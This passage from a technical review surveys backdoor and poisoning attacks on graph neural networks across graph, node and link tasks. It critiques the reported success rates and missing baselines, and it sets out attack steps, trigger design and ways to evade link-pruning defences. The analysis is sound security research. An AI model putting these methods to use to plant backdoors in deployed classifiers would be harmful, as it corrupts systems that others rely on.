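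In both published versions of the formulas, the model trains only on $\ell_{\text{ret}}$, which rewards it for staying close to the original model but not for responding to a trigger. Taken literally, this procedure would leave the model almost unchanged, and the generator would learn triggers that fool an ordinary GNN. The implementation presumably changed the model more than that, because accuracy fell even on nodes that the trigger could not reach, which only altered weights could cause. Xi and colleagues report no clean-model baseline, which would show how much the tampering added.

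### One method on two tasks

Xi and colleagues compare GTA with two simpler attacks that use the same trigger for every input. One fixes the trigger as a complete subgraph and optimises a single feature vector that all its nodes share. The other optimises the trigger's links and each node's features separately. The table gives attack success rates, followed by the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

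| Task and dataset | Complete subgraph | Single optimised trigger | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs: WinMal (Windows programs) | 87.2% (1.8) | 94.4% (1.2) | 100% (0.0) |
| Graphs: AIDS (molecules) | 89.4% (1.7) | 95.5% (1.3) | 98.0% (1.4) |
| Graphs: Toxicant (molecules) | 80.2% (0.6) | 85.5% (0.0) | 99.8% (0.4) |
| Nodes: Bitcoin (transactions) | 52.1% (0.9) | 68.6% (1.2) | 89.7% (0.9) |
| Nodes: Facebook (pages) | 42.6% (4.0) | 59.6% (2.9) | 69.1% (2.4) |

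In the graph experiments shown here, the attacker had a sample equal to 1% of the victim's dataset. With the smallest sample tested, GTA still reached a 91.4% success rate on AIDS, its lowest on any graph task in this set, and reduced accuracy by 2.1 points.

GTA was somewhat less successful on nodes than on graphs, and the fixed triggers' success fell much more. On Bitcoin, GTA, which tailors the trigger to its surroundings, beat the better fixed trigger by 21 points, compared with 3 to 14 points on the graph datasets. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the size and variety of the networks. A molecule has a few dozen atoms at most, whereas a network of thousands of nodes contains many kinds of neighbourhood, and one trigger is unlikely to suit them all.

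The node attack was also tested on a harder task than the graph attack. Xi and colleagues replaced 100 subgraphs with triggers and measured success over all unlabelled nodes within $K$ hops, including the trigger's own nodes. An average Facebook page in their data has about 17 links, so a six-node trigger may have around 100 direct neighbours, and the two-layer GNN also lets it affect their neighbours. The 69.1% is an average over all these nodes. An attacker targeting one page next to the trigger would probably succeed more often, but the paper gives no separate figure for such pages.

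This way of counting also changes the effect of trigger size. In graph classification, the attack's success rate kept rising as the trigger grew from 2 nodes to 6, but in node classification it rose and then dipped slightly as the trigger grew from 3 nodes to 15. Xi and colleagues suggest that a larger trigger has more influence but also more nodes to convert, and that the number of nodes eventually grows faster than the influence.

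They attribute the gap between Bitcoin and Facebook to the features. Every Facebook feature is either 0 or 1, which leaves less room for a carefully tuned value. Another plausible cause is that the trigger's effect is diluted more on Facebook, where the average page has two and a half times as many links as the average Bitcoin transaction. The Facebook model also averages over neighbours, while the Bitcoin model is a GAT, which can learn to give a trigger node extra weight.

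The two halves of the table differ in other ways too. For graph classification, the default trigger had three nodes and the attacker could change all their features. For node classification, it had six nodes and the attacker could change only 10% of the features. This limit mattered, since raising the share from 1% to 50% added 15 points on Bitcoin. Xi and colleagues also do not say whether they excluded nodes that already belonged to the target class. Such nodes make up 27% of the Bitcoin network and 10% of the Facebook network, so if they were counted, a trigger with no effect would score roughly that much.

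So the experiment shows that one design can work on both tasks, but the difference between 98% and 69% does not measure how much moving from graphs to nodes weakens the attack.

### GTA on pre-trained models and real programs

Xi and colleagues tested the tampering on a model published by other researchers, a five-layer GCN trained on 456,000 molecules from the ChEMBL database. A victim might download such a model and adapt it to a smaller task. With a 1% sample of the victim's data, GTA's attack success rate was 99.0% on AIDS and 96.4% on Toxicant, and accuracy fell by 1.2 and 0.1 points.

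They conclude that attacks work slightly better on such a model than on one trained from scratch, perhaps because its knowledge transfers better. Both fixed triggers did work better, but GTA improved only on AIDS, where its success rate rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. On Toxicant, its success rate fell from 99.8% to 96.4%.

The attacker did not know in advance which classifier the victim would use, and the choice made a moderate difference to the attack's success. On Toxicant, the success rate was 99.5% when the victim added a naive Bayes classifier to the backdoored GNN, 94.0% with gradient boosting and 90.1% with a random forest.

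The researchers also tested whether an attacker could produce the trigger in a real object instead of editing a graph. They repackaged Android apps so that their call graphs, which record which functions call which, contained the trigger. They only added calls that do nothing. The attack succeeded 94.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% when they could change the links freely. The dataset has only 211 apps, so this difference amounts to very few of them. The altered apps still worked when the researchers installed them and tested them by hand.

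There is no such test for node classification. Xi and colleagues doubt the attack would be as easy there, because an attacker may control only a few accounts on a social network, and ordinary changes in the network may undo the fake links.

### How many nodes must the attacker poison?

Most later papers on graph backdoors deal with node classification, according to *BadImplant*. Dai and colleagues returned to poisoning the training data, with an attacker who never touches the model. They attached three-node triggers to randomly chosen papers in the OGB-arxiv citation network and relabeled those papers as the target class. The victim then trained a GraphSAGE model on the poisoned graph.

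Dai and colleagues compared three kinds of trigger. Two have random links, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack, but their nodes also needed features. One copies features from real nodes, and the other draws them from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the real features. The third comes from a GTA-style generator. They call it GTA, but it is a data-poisoning version, in which the attacker trains the generator against a surrogate model that stands in for the unknown victim model.

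| Poisoned nodes | Random links, copied features | Random links, generated features | GTA-style generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that existing attacks need too large a budget. They are clearly right about random triggers, since poisoning 2,400 nodes with three-node triggers means creating 7,200 new nodes. The false labels would also be conspicuous. Only about a tenth of the papers have labels, spread over 40 subject classes, so an average class has about 340 to 420 labeled papers. The 2,400 false labels would outnumber the true ones in such a class by about six to one.

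Poisoning raised the success rate of random triggers about as much on nodes as on whole graphs, though the comparison is rough because the datasets, features and trigger sizes all differ. The 800 poisoned nodes in the table are about 5% of the labelled ones, and the triggers succeeded 34.5% or 54.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues poisoned the same share of graphs and had 75% to 82% success, but much of that came from clean models that gave the target class anyway, and poisoning added only 23 to 58 points. On OGB-arxiv the baseline must be close to zero, because with 80 poisoned nodes the random triggers succeeded less than once in a thousand attempts. Poisoning therefore accounts for nearly all of the 34.5% and 54.3%.

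The success rates for random triggers are also less stable than the first table suggests. Dai and colleagues report the 2,400-node attack again in a second table, as the baseline for a test of defences, and describe the settings as the same. In that table the two random triggers succeed 61.0% and 70.8% of the time, about 15 points less than before, while the generator succeeds 94.8% of the time in both tables. Dai and colleagues do not explain the difference. The three triggers rank in the same order in both tables, but a gap of 10 or 15 points between random triggers in this experiment is weak evidence that one is better.

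### UGBA: better hosts and less conspicuous triggers

Dai and colleagues designed their own attack, UGBA (unnoticeable graph backdoor attack), to need fewer poisoned nodes and evade a simple check for odd links. It changes the choice of host nodes and the design of the trigger.

Random selection wastes part of the budget, because several hosts may be near-duplicates of one another. UGBA first trains a GCN on the labelled nodes and uses it to compute a vector for every unlabelled node. Within each class other than the target class, it groups these vectors into clusters. It then scores each node $v$ in a cluster with centre $h_c$:

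$$m(v) = \lVert h_v - h_c \rVert_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v)$$

The first term is small for typical members of the cluster. The second penalises nodes with many links, because their false labels would harm more neighbours. The paper says to choose the nodes with the highest scores. This must be a mistake, since those nodes would be the least typical and have the most links. With a budget of 160 on OGB-arxiv, the method picks about four hosts from each of the 39 other classes.

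The trigger generator is simpler than GTA's. It reads only the host's own features, and an MLP turns them into the features and links of up to three new nodes. The attacker trains this generator in alternation with a surrogate GCN. The surrogate learns from the correctly labelled nodes together with the poisoned ones, so here the model in the inner loop does learn to respond to the trigger. The generator then minimises

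$$\sum_{v} \ell\big(f_s(v \oplus g_v),\, y_t\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{v} \sum_{(j,k) \in E_v} \max\big(0,\; T - \cos(x_j, x_k)\big)$$

where $f_s(v \oplus g_v)$ is the surrogate's prediction for node $v$ with its trigger attached, and $E_v$ contains the trigger's internal links and the link to the host. The first sum rewards triggers that put any node, not only the poisoned ones, in the target class. The second penalises each link whose two ends have a cosine similarity below the threshold $T$.

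This penalty responds to homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other. Papers mostly cite papers on similar subjects, so a link between very different nodes stands out, and a defender can delete it. UGBA's generator, unlike GTA's, accounts for this by making trigger nodes that look like plausible neighbours of their host. A value of $T$ above 0.2 was enough on Pubmed, a citation network of medical papers, but OGB-arxiv required more than 0.8 because its real links join more similar nodes.

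The table gives Dai and colleagues' attack success rates on new nodes. Each rate is an average over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT victim models, with five runs per model and no defence.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | Random triggers, average | GTA, average | UGBA, average | UGBA on GCN | UGBA on GraphSAGE | UGBA on GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 35–43% | 90.3% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
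| Pubmed | 40 | 30–32% | 86.6% | 92.3% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Flickr | 80 | 0% | 88.6% | 97.4% | 96.9% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 1–11% | 75.0% | 96.6% | 98.8% | 91.0% | 100% |

(The published averages for Pubmed do not match the results for individual models, which average 97.4% for UGBA and 92.2% for GTA.) Clean accuracy hardly changed. The largest drop was on OGB-arxiv, from 65.5% to 64.1%.

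With no defence in place, UGBA's lead over GTA is narrower than the averages imply. On Cora and Flickr, GTA matched or beat UGBA against GCN and GraphSAGE, with a success rate of at least 98.9% each time. GTA's averages on these datasets are lower because its success against GAT varied widely between runs, with a mean of 72% on Cora (standard deviation 28 points) and 66% on Flickr (35 points). UGBA was far steadier. UGBA has a clear advantage on OGB-arxiv, where GTA reached only 55.5% against GraphSAGE and 75.2% against GCN. OGB-arxiv is the largest network and has by far the most classes, so the poisoned nodes have the most variety to cover and careful selection of hosts should help most.

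When Dai and colleagues replaced the selection step with random choice, success fell and varied more from run to run. They also compared UGBA on Pubmed with GBAST, an earlier attack that picks central hosts with many links. Against a GCN, GBAST's success rate was 55.1% and UGBA's was 96.3%. The two attacks also use different triggers, so the whole gap can't be attributed to host selection.

It is less certain how much of this success depends on poisoning. A learned trigger may also fool a clean model, and Dai and colleagues do not test UGBA's triggers on one. The closest evidence is their comparison with TDGIA and AGIA, two attacks that attach optimised nodes at test time without any poisoning. Against three hardened models on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, these attacks succeeded between 42% and 79% of the time, and UGBA between 94% and 99.9%. UGBA led by at least 20 percentage points in every case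 and by more than 50 in one. Poisoning evidently helps, but an attacker who can attach well-designed nodes to a target has a fair chance of success without it.

### More than one target class

Each of these attacks targets a single class. An attacker might want to choose between several, for example to have the same page classified as a government body one day and a company the next. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attack by Yourself* that trigger generators handle this badly because they are small networks that have no information about how different subgraphs push a node towards different classes. The numbers below are from the paper's 2024 preprint.

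As evidence, Li and colleagues gave UGBA a separate generator for each target class on Flickr, a network of images with seven classes.

| Target classes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA's average success | 99.7% | 98.1% | 65.5% | 49.2% | 34.6% | 29.9% | 24.7% |

As average success declines, its product with the number of classes stays between 1.7 and 2.0 from the second column onwards. It is as if the attacker could control about two classes, however many triggers there were. The averages don't show whether two triggers worked every time or all of them worked some of the time.

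Li and colleagues replace the generators with a pool of ready-made triggers, taken from the graph under attack. Their method, EUMC, works as follows.

1. The attacker samples hundreds of small subgraphs around random nodes and trains a clean GCN.
2. The attacker attaches each subgraph to a set of representative nodes, chosen by UGBA's clustering, and measures how the GCN's predicted probabilities change on average.
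3. If the probability of some class rises by more than 0.2, the subgraph becomes a candidate trigger for that class. The pool keeps the 40 strongest candidates per class.
4. The attacker refines the pool against a surrogate model, with a two-level optimisation and a similarity penalty like UGBA's.
5. To attack a node, the attacker picks the trigger for the desired class whose features most resemble the node's. The most similar trigger node gets a link to the target, as does any other above a similarity threshold.

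The third step selects subgraphs that already mislead a clean model. This makes the poisoning easier, but some of the later success would occur without poisoning. Li and colleagues do not measure how much.

Their main experiment makes every class a target. The table shows average success over all classes and the three victim models, without a defence.

| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned nodes | Random trigger | GTA | UGBA | EUMC |
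|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100 | 14.3% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 150 | 33.3% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 96.4% |
| Bitcoin | 3 | 300 | 33.3% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Facebook | 4 | 100 | 25.0% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 91.7% |
| Flickr | 7 | 300 | 14.3% | 93.1% | 24.6% | 90.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 800 | 2.5% | 68.4% | 63.7% | 83.8% |

The random trigger's scores are exactly one divided by the number of classes. A trigger with no effect would produce the same scores if the test included nodes that truly belong to the target class. Each node is assigned to one class, so with seven classes the average over all seven targets is one in seven. These scores are therefore the baseline for the other columns. UGBA's 24.6% on Flickr is only 10 points above the baseline, while EUMC's 83.8% on OGB-arxiv is 81 points above.

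EUMC had the highest average on five of the six datasets. The exception was Flickr, where GTA beat it with 93.1%. This undermines Li and colleagues' explanation, because GTA also relies on a generator. UGBA and DPGBA (53.5%), the two generator attacks that did badly on Flickr, both add constraints to make triggers look natural. The number of classes can't fully explain the problem either, since UGBA reached 63.7% with 40 target classes on OGB-arxiv. Li and colleagues mention unbalanced class sizes as a possible reason for the failure on Flickr, which fits these results better than a general weakness of generators. However, GTA's triggers are much easier to prune, so its lead on Flickr holds only against an unprotected model.

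EUMC's results also vary with the victim model. On Flickr it reached 98.6% against GCN and 78.1% against GAT, while on OGB-arxiv it reached 78.3% against GCN and 98.6% against GAT. The Bitcoin results deserve less weight than the others. Clean accuracy there is 78.3% for every attack in the main comparison, probably because the models gave nearly every clean node the same label, which would leave little normal behaviour for a backdoor to preserve.

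### What carried over and what had to be redesigned

Subgraph triggers also work on node classification, but the attack is less efficient than on graph classification. A GNN that labels nodes will associate a small attached subgraph with a false label, just as a graph classifier does, and even random triggers work if the attacker can poison enough nodes. In a large network, an attacker who can poison only a few nodes needs learned triggers, and in the largest network tested also needed to choose carefully which nodes to attach them to.

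The subgraph itself seems to matter less in node classification than in graph classification. Zhang and colleagues used degree as the only feature, so their model could recognise a trigger only by its links. Node classifiers usually have rich features, and UGBA can succeed largely through these. When Dai and colleagues varied the size of its trigger on OGB-arxiv, two-node triggers succeeded 98.9% of the time, and triggers of three to five nodes did no better. A single-node trigger, which has no internal structure, still succeeded 83.0% of the time.

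Li and colleagues found something similar when they randomized parts of EUMC's initialization on Flickr. Starting from random links lowered average success from 89.4% to 82.0%, and starting from random features lowered it to 61.5%. The standard deviation across victim models was as high as 37 points, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. Still, both experiments suggest that a node classifier responds mainly to the features of the trigger's nodes, and less to how those nodes link to one another.

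Attackers still use subgraphs as triggers. *BadGCL* (2026), an attack on node classifiers that keep learning as new data arrives, attaches a small trigger to an anchor node and learns the trigger's features and links. It also sets a target density for the trigger, as Zhang and colleagues did for their random graphs.

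## Can a node classifier be attacked without false labels or added subgraphs?

Most of the node attacks described so far attach nodes to the training graph or replace part of it, and they also give the poisoned nodes false labels. An attacker may be unable to do one or both. Node classifiers seem to respond mainly to the features of the trigger's nodes, so an attacker would naturally give up the links first.

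### Triggers made only of features

An attacker can put the trigger in a node's own features, for example by adding certain words to a paper or editing an account's profile. This adds no suspicious links, but averaging dilutes the trigger much as it dilutes an attached node. The node's own features make up 25% of the first-layer average when it has 3 neighbours and 1% when it has 98. An attacker who attaches nodes can offset the dilution by attaching more, but a node has only one feature vector. GraphSAGE avoids much of this dilution by giving a node's own features a separate set of weights.

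In 2021, Xu and colleagues tested a feature trigger on the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer, where each feature records whether a paper contains a certain word. They set 10% of the features to 1 in 15% of the labelled training papers and gave those papers false labels. On Cora, that means 143 words in each of about 81 papers. Against GAT, the attack succeeded 84% to 86% of the time on Cora and 95% to 96% on CiteSeer. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

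They chose the words with GraphLIME, a method that estimates which features matter most to a prediction, but the choice hardly mattered. Random words did slightly better than the most or least important ones, probably because the trigger was so large. An average Cora paper contains only about 18 of the 1,433 words, so a paper with 143 more stands out to the classifier whichever words they are, and a defender could notice it just as easily.

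*SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller trigger. The attacker may change 2% of the features or five features, whichever is more, in at most 1% of the training nodes. The attacker still gives these nodes false labels.

1. The attacker trains a clean GNN and picks the nodes whose predictions are most uncertain, taking equal numbers from each predicted class.
2. The attacker ranks the features by how much they help the clean model across all labelled nodes, and selects the top ones.
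3. A generator reads a summary of the node and its neighbourhood and computes how much to add to each selected feature. The attacker trains it in alternation with a surrogate model.

The ranking in the second step uses a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what one member adds to a group:

$$\phi(m) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{m\}} \binom{|D|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(r(S\cup\{m\}) - r(S)\big)$$

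Here $D$ is the set of all features, and $r(S)$ measures how well the clean model predicts from the features in $S$ alone. The formula averages the improvement from adding feature $m$ over every possible set of other features. With 128 features there are $2^{127}$ such sets, so the attacker has to estimate the average from a sample.

SPEAR succeeded against an undefended GCN 98.9% of the time on Cora, 95.0% on Pubmed and 97.0% on OGB-arxiv. UGBA, which attaches nodes, succeeded about as often. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than without the attack. On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR's success rate stayed between 96% and 98% against four other models, though clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points with GAT.

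When Ding and colleagues replaced the neighbourhood summary with a network that uses only the node's own features, SPEAR's success rate fell by 22 points on Cora, 4 on Pubmed and 1 on OGB-arxiv. They also barred SPEAR from changing 95% of the features, as a bank might protect credit records, and it still succeeded at least 95% of the time on all three datasets. That left about six features to choose from on OGB-arxiv, so the attack does not seem to depend on finding the few best ones.

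It is less clear how conspicuous the changes are. SPEAR has a term meant to keep the altered features similar to the originals, but the published formula rewards larger changes, which must be a sign error. The paper also limits the number of changed features more firmly than the size of each change.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, do limit the feature values an attacker can use. In their attack, ABARC, an altered feature must stay within the range seen in the data, and a whole number must remain whole. The cosine similarity between a node's old and new feature vectors must exceed 0.5. Within these limits, the attacker takes the 30% of features that matter most to a node's prediction and sets them all to one common value.

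ABARC also cuts some of the node's links so that its neighbours dilute the trigger less. One passage in the paper says to cut links to similar neighbours, but in the formula, the algorithm and the worked example, the attack cuts links to dissimilar ones. In the example, the node loses two of its four links. The attack therefore needs control over existing links, even though it adds no structure.

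With access to 5% of the nodes, ABARC succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points. However, the limits described cannot all have applied on Cora, where 30% of the features is 430 words. If a paper with 18 words ends up with at least 430, its similarity to the original is at most $\sqrt{18/430}$, or about 0.2. Either the attack relaxed a limit or the trigger deleted words instead of adding them. The attack's high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a realistic feature trigger works.

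### Why true labels make a trigger hard to learn

In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to training nodes that already belong to the target class. Every label stays correct, so checking nodes against their labels will reveal no mismatch, and the attacker needs no access to the labelling process. However, learning the trigger improves the model's training predictions much less, because the nodes' original features already help predict the label.

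A simplified model with two classes shows why. Suppose the evidence from a node's own features and neighbours adds up to $a$, and the trigger adds a learned weight $w$. The model's probability for the node's recorded label is $p = \sigma(a + w)$, and training changes $w$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = 1 - p.$$

If a physics paper has the label "biology", the model may give that label a probability of 0.05, so the push on the trigger's weight is 0.95. If a biology paper has the same label, and its ordinary features already lead the model to give that label a probability of 0.95, the push is only 0.05, or one-nineteenth as strong.

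In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, first circulated in March 2026, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2027) measured how well older attacks work with true labels. With 100 poisoned nodes on Pubmed, UGBA succeeded 71.1% of the time, GTA 38.4%, and random subgraphs 22.2%, no better than chance with three classes. In the original experiments with false labels, UGBA and GTA had both succeeded about 90% of the time with only 40 poisoned nodes.

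Tripling the number of poisoned nodes to 300 raised each of these rates by less than one point. If the models were learning the triggers from the poisoned nodes, more examples should have raised the rates further. The remaining success may come largely from triggers that would also fool a clean model.

An explanation method gave a similar picture on Cora. Among the three nodes that mattered most to a poisoned node's prediction, trigger nodes made up 42% with UGBA, 21% with GTA and 12% with random subgraphs. The paper also proves an upper limit on the attack's success when trigger nodes make up a share $\gamma$ of less than half of a node's $k$ most important neighbours:

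$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(v)=y_t\big) \le \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\frac{1}{2}-\gamma)^2\,\lVert W\mu_t - W\mu_y\rVert^2}{2dS^2\lVert W\rVert^2}\right)$$

$W$ holds the model's weights, $\mu_t$ and $\mu_y$ are the average features of the target class and the node's true class, $d$ is the number of features and $S$ is their largest possible size. The limit falls as the trigger's share shrinks, which fits the experiments, but it is far too loose to explain them, so the measured shares are better evidence than the theorem. On Cora, with about 18 words per paper and five important neighbours, the limit is never below about 98%, even if none of the five is a trigger node.

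### Clean-label attacks that work

An attacker can avoid false labels and added subgraphs by using a trigger that the model already associates with the target class. In *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024) take the target-class node with the most links and copy its largest feature values into other nodes of that class. At test time, the attacker copies the same values into the node to be misclassified. The attack changes no links or labels.

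With ChebNet as the victim model, the average attack success rate over all target classes was 88% on Cora, 99% on CiteSeer, 89% on Pubmed and 98.5% on Flickr. The attacker poisoned 4% of the training nodes, or about six papers on Cora. On Flickr, where class sizes vary widely, 4% of all training nodes equals more than 40% of the training nodes in five of the seven possible target classes, and all of them in one class.

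Xing and colleagues also ran the attack with false labels on randomly chosen nodes, which shows how keeping the labels true affects its success. Against GraphSAGE, average success was 80% with true labels and 96% with false ones on Cora, and 76% and 82% on Pubmed. On CiteSeer and Flickr the gap was under two points. Results also differed widely between target classes. For one class on Cora, success fell from 98.5% with false labels to 47.6% with true ones.

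Much of the trigger's success may come from its positions, which hold features typical of the target class. When the researchers put the same values in random positions, the success rate against GraphSAGE on Cora fell to between 21% and 65%, depending on the target class. Copying those typical features into a test node might mislead a clean model too. All three victim models in these experiments give a node's own features separate weights, so the results may not carry over to a GCN.

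*PerCBA*, an earlier attack from 2023 by Yang, Li and colleagues, poisons unlabeled nodes. It sets 60 of a node's features to 1, then adjusts others until the model's internal vector for that node resembles that of a target-class node. Its success rate ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the dataset and model, and clean accuracy fell by up to 4.6 points. The attacker needs the target model's weights to compute the changes.

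It is hard to see how PerCBA's poisoned nodes could have planted the backdoor. The attack poisons unlabelled nodes that have no links, or whose links it removes. In a GNN that trains only on labelled nodes, a node with neither a label nor links has no effect on the weights. The attack also makes small changes to all the other unlabelled nodes, which could explain the backdoor. If they don't, either the training must use unlabelled nodes in some other way or the trigger must work without poisoning.

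In *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the attacker first uses a surrogate GCN to score each node in the target class, then picks those with low confidence and few links. Low confidence helps because, in the simplified model above, the push towards learning the trigger is ten times as strong at a confidence of 0.5 as at 0.95.

The attacker then uses GraphLIME to find the 5% of features that matter most on average in these nodes. A small network learns one fixed set of values for these features that raises the surrogate's confidence in the target class. The attack leaves links and labels unchanged, and two penalties keep each altered node similar to its neighbours and to its original version.

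Xia and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training nodes on Cora and CiteSeer and 1% on Pubmed. The attack's success rate was between 94% and 100% against four models, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. It is unclear from their formula whether the success rate excludes nodes that truly belong to the target class. On Cora they appear to have targeted the largest class, which has 30% of the nodes, so a trigger with no effect could score about 30% if those nodes are counted.

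These values are also trained against a surrogate that has seen only clean data, as they would be in a test-time attack. Success on Pubmed did rise as the number of poisoned nodes grew from 30 to 150, so the poisoning probably contributed something, but there is no clean-model baseline to show how much.

Zhang, Ma and Dai go further and train the trigger to dominate the prediction. Their attack, BA-Logic, attaches small subgraphs to uncertain nodes of the target class, so it gives up false labels but not added structure. It measures how sensitive the target-class score $\hat{y}_t$ is to each node $j$ in the neighbourhood, $S_j = \lVert \partial \hat{y}_t / \partial x_j \rVert_2$, and adds this penalty to the trigger generator's loss:

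$$\sum_v \max\Big(0,\; T - \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{trigger}} S_j + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{clean nodes}} S_j\Big)$$

The penalty is zero once the prediction's sensitivity to the trigger nodes exceeds its sensitivity to all the clean nodes together by $T$. As in UGBA, the attacker alternates between training the generator and training a surrogate, but here all the labels are true. The attacker can't control the victim's weights, so the attack relies on the victim learning much the same thing from the triggers as the surrogate did.

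In experiments, BA-Logic succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv against GCN, GAT and GIN, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. No other attack exceeded 72% with true labels. BA-Logic also succeeded at least 93% of the time on four networks in which linked nodes tend to differ, so it does not depend on homophily. Removing the sensitivity penalty lowered success sharply, which suggests that the penalty matters as well as the choice of nodes.

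### Poisoning only the labels

An attacker who can corrupt labels by filing false reports, but cannot edit the training graph, can use features already in the data as the trigger. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) describes such an attack. The attacker finds feature dimensions that influence predictions, chooses a pattern in them, and changes the labels of training nodes that have this pattern to the target class. The model learns to associate the pattern with that class, as it would if the attacker had inserted the pattern. The paper reports a success rate of 99% with little effect on normal accuracy.

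The attacker still has to make sure that the node they want misclassified has the pattern, which is easiest if the node is their own account.

A natural trigger also sets off the backdoor by accident. If 2% of ordinary nodes have the pattern and the backdoor always works, the model puts all of them in the target class, which can lower accuracy by up to two percentage points. A rarer pattern causes fewer errors but gives the attacker fewer nodes to relabel. An attacker who inserts an artificial trigger can avoid this trade-off by choosing a pattern that no clean node has.

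### A trigger for an unmodified model

*Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) describes an attacker who designs the features of a single node so that a normally trained model misclassifies a target node once the two are linked. The attack requires no poisoning and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

One version of the attack simplifies the search for features by ignoring the nonlinear step between GCN layers. Without that step, a new node with features $x_\tau$ adds $c\,x_\tau^\top W$ to the target node's class scores, where $W$ combines the weights of both layers and $c$ depends on the links. If features are 0 or 1, the attacker sets to 1 those that most favour the target class over the true one. For a new node with a single link, $c$ is about 0.22 if the target node has 3 other neighbours and 0.04 if it has 98. Nodes with many neighbours are therefore harder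 to attack, as they are with other attached triggers.

The paper reports almost 100% success on two social networks and two citation networks. Accuracy could not fall, because the model is unchanged.

The paper calls this a backdoor because the model behaves normally until a particular node appears, and the attacker can reuse that node on many targets. In NIST's terms, however, it is evasion, because the attacker acts only at test time. The training data contains no poison, so cleaning it doesn't help the defender, and the clean-model baseline equals the attack's full success rate.

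One well-designed node misled an unpoisoned model almost every time, which is another reason to measure that baseline in the other attacks.

### What each attack needs and achieves

The table cannot be used to rank the attacks, because none of the main results for the poisoning attacks comes with a clean-model baseline and the shares of poisoned nodes refer to different totals. Xia and colleagues train on 70% of all nodes, while on one of PerCBA's datasets only 0.4% have labels. Results for the same attack can also vary widely between studies. Xu and colleagues' feature trigger succeeded 95% of the time against GAT on CiteSeer in their own test, but Xia and colleagues measured 71% with a smaller trigger and fewer poisoned nodes, and Dong and colleagues measured 40%.

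| Attack | Changes to the training data | Labels of poisoned nodes | Change at test time | Success rate | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 10% of features in 15% of labelled nodes | False | Features | 84–96% | 0.7–2.2 |
| SPEAR (Ding and colleagues) | 2% of features, or five, in up to 1% of nodes | False | Features | 95–99% | 0–1.7 |
| ABARC (Dong and colleagues) | 30% of features and some links, with access to 5% of nodes | False | Features and deleted links | 96–100% | 0.3–1.9 |
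| Xing and colleagues | 5% of features in 4% of nodes | True | Features | 1.5–100%, depending on class and model | Mostly under 3 |
| PerCBA | Features and links of 0.2–3.6% of nodes, plus small changes to other unlabelled nodes | None | Features | 34–96% | Up to 4.6 |
| Xia and colleagues | 5% of features in 1–2% of nodes | True | Features | 94–100% | Up to 0.4 |
| BA-Logic | Subgraphs attached to target-class nodes | True | An attached subgraph | 95–100% | Up to 1.4 |
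| Clean-graph attack | Labels only | False | Features, if the target lacks the pattern | 99% | Little |
| Neighbouring attack | None | No poisoned nodes | A link to one designed node | Almost 100% | 0 |

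## Do triggers work on link prediction and edge classification?

Most research on edge-level backdoors deals with link prediction rather than edge classification, which labels links that already exist. Yang and colleagues describe edge classification in their survey's introduction to GNNs, but both edge-level attacks they list target link prediction.

The two tasks also get their labels from different places. In link prediction, the label is part of the graph. A pair counts as linked if the data contain a link, so an attacker only has to get a false friendship or purchase into the records to give a pair a false label. In edge classification, the label usually comes from outside the graph, for instance from a customer who disputes a payment, and the attacker has to corrupt that source.

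### Making earlier triggers reach both endpoints

Whole-graph triggers fail on link prediction if they do not reach the pair of nodes whose link is being predicted, and feature triggers do not carry over directly either. Zheng and colleagues point out that the links in their graphs have no features to alter. An attacker could instead alter the features of both endpoints, but would then need to control two existing nodes.

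Zheng and colleagues adapted two older attacks by including the link's endpoints in the trigger subgraph. Across five datasets and five models, random subgraphs like those of Zhang and colleagues succeeded 56% of the time on average, and GTA 62%. Zheng and colleagues' own attack, Link-Backdoor, did better by adding new nodes.

### Link-Backdoor

1. The attacker trains a clean link-prediction model. In the white-box version this is the victim's own model, and in the black-box version it is a surrogate.
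2. The attacker adds two nodes to the graph and chooses some unlinked pairs to poison. The two new nodes and the two endpoints of a pair form the trigger, with random links among them at first.
3. The attacker computes how the loss $L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(f(\hat G, E_n) - 1\big)^2$ would change with each possible trigger link and each feature of the new nodes. $f(\hat G, E_n)$ is the predicted probability of a link for pair $E_n$ in the graph with triggers, so the loss is small when the model predicts links for all $N$ pairs.
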